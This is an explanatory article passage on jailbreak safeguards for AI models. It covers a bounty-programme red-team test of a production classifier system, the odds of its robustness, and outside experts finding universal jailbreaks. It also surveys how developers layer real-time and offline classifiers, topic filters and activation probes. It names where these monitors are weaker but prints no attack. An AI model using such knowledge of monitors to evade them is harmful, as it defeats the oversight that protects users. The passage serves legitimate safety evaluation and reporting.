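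That is a strong result for a system that uses so little compute, but one vulnerability is too few to rank it reliably above its predecessor. If it were as robust as the cascade of two text classifiers, there would be about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as robust as the older design with separate input and output classifiers, the chance would be about 12%. This is moderate evidence that it is more robust than the older design, and weak evidence that it is more robust than the text cascade.

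Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test conditions for the two cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, which counts in the production system's favour, but the changes also make the discovery rates harder to compare with those of the earlier systems.

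Anthropic developed the system, designed the tests, paid the participants and graded the results with its own procedure. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions, but don't report those results separately. They disclose that experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers after participants inside the programme had found none. The production system could also have universal jailbreaks that participants missed.

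### Where developers place their monitors

Developers mostly describe their deployed systems as layered. An earlier safeguards plan from Anthropic combines real-time classifiers, which can block a response, with more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards. An offline classifier can't stop a harmful response from reaching the user, but it doesn't slow responses and can help the developer find attacks that the real-time monitors missed.

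OpenAI's first layer, unlike Anthropic's, checks the topic. Cunningham and colleagues quote the 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, the system runs further checks that need more compute. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a jailbreak, but a topic filter sends ordinary biology questions to the second stage along with the dangerous ones.

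Anthropic uses a probe and a classifier against cyberattacks in Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, according to NeuralTrust, a security company that sells similar products. The probe screens activations across all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to the classifier, which is a trained language model. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the same basic arrangement against a different danger. NeuralTrust doesn't say whether the final decision combines both scores.

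The rules for Opus 5 are also meant to limit false alarms for legitimate security work. They allow all users to search for vulnerabilities in source code, as developers routinely do with their own programs, but block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme to have some of the blocks lifted, which helps the people most likely to trigger false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive for everyone else.

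A safeguard can also switch to another model instead of refusing. The change log of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions a safeguard that triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as part of the restrictions on using the models to develop frontier language models. A user who triggers it can still get an answer from the Opus model.
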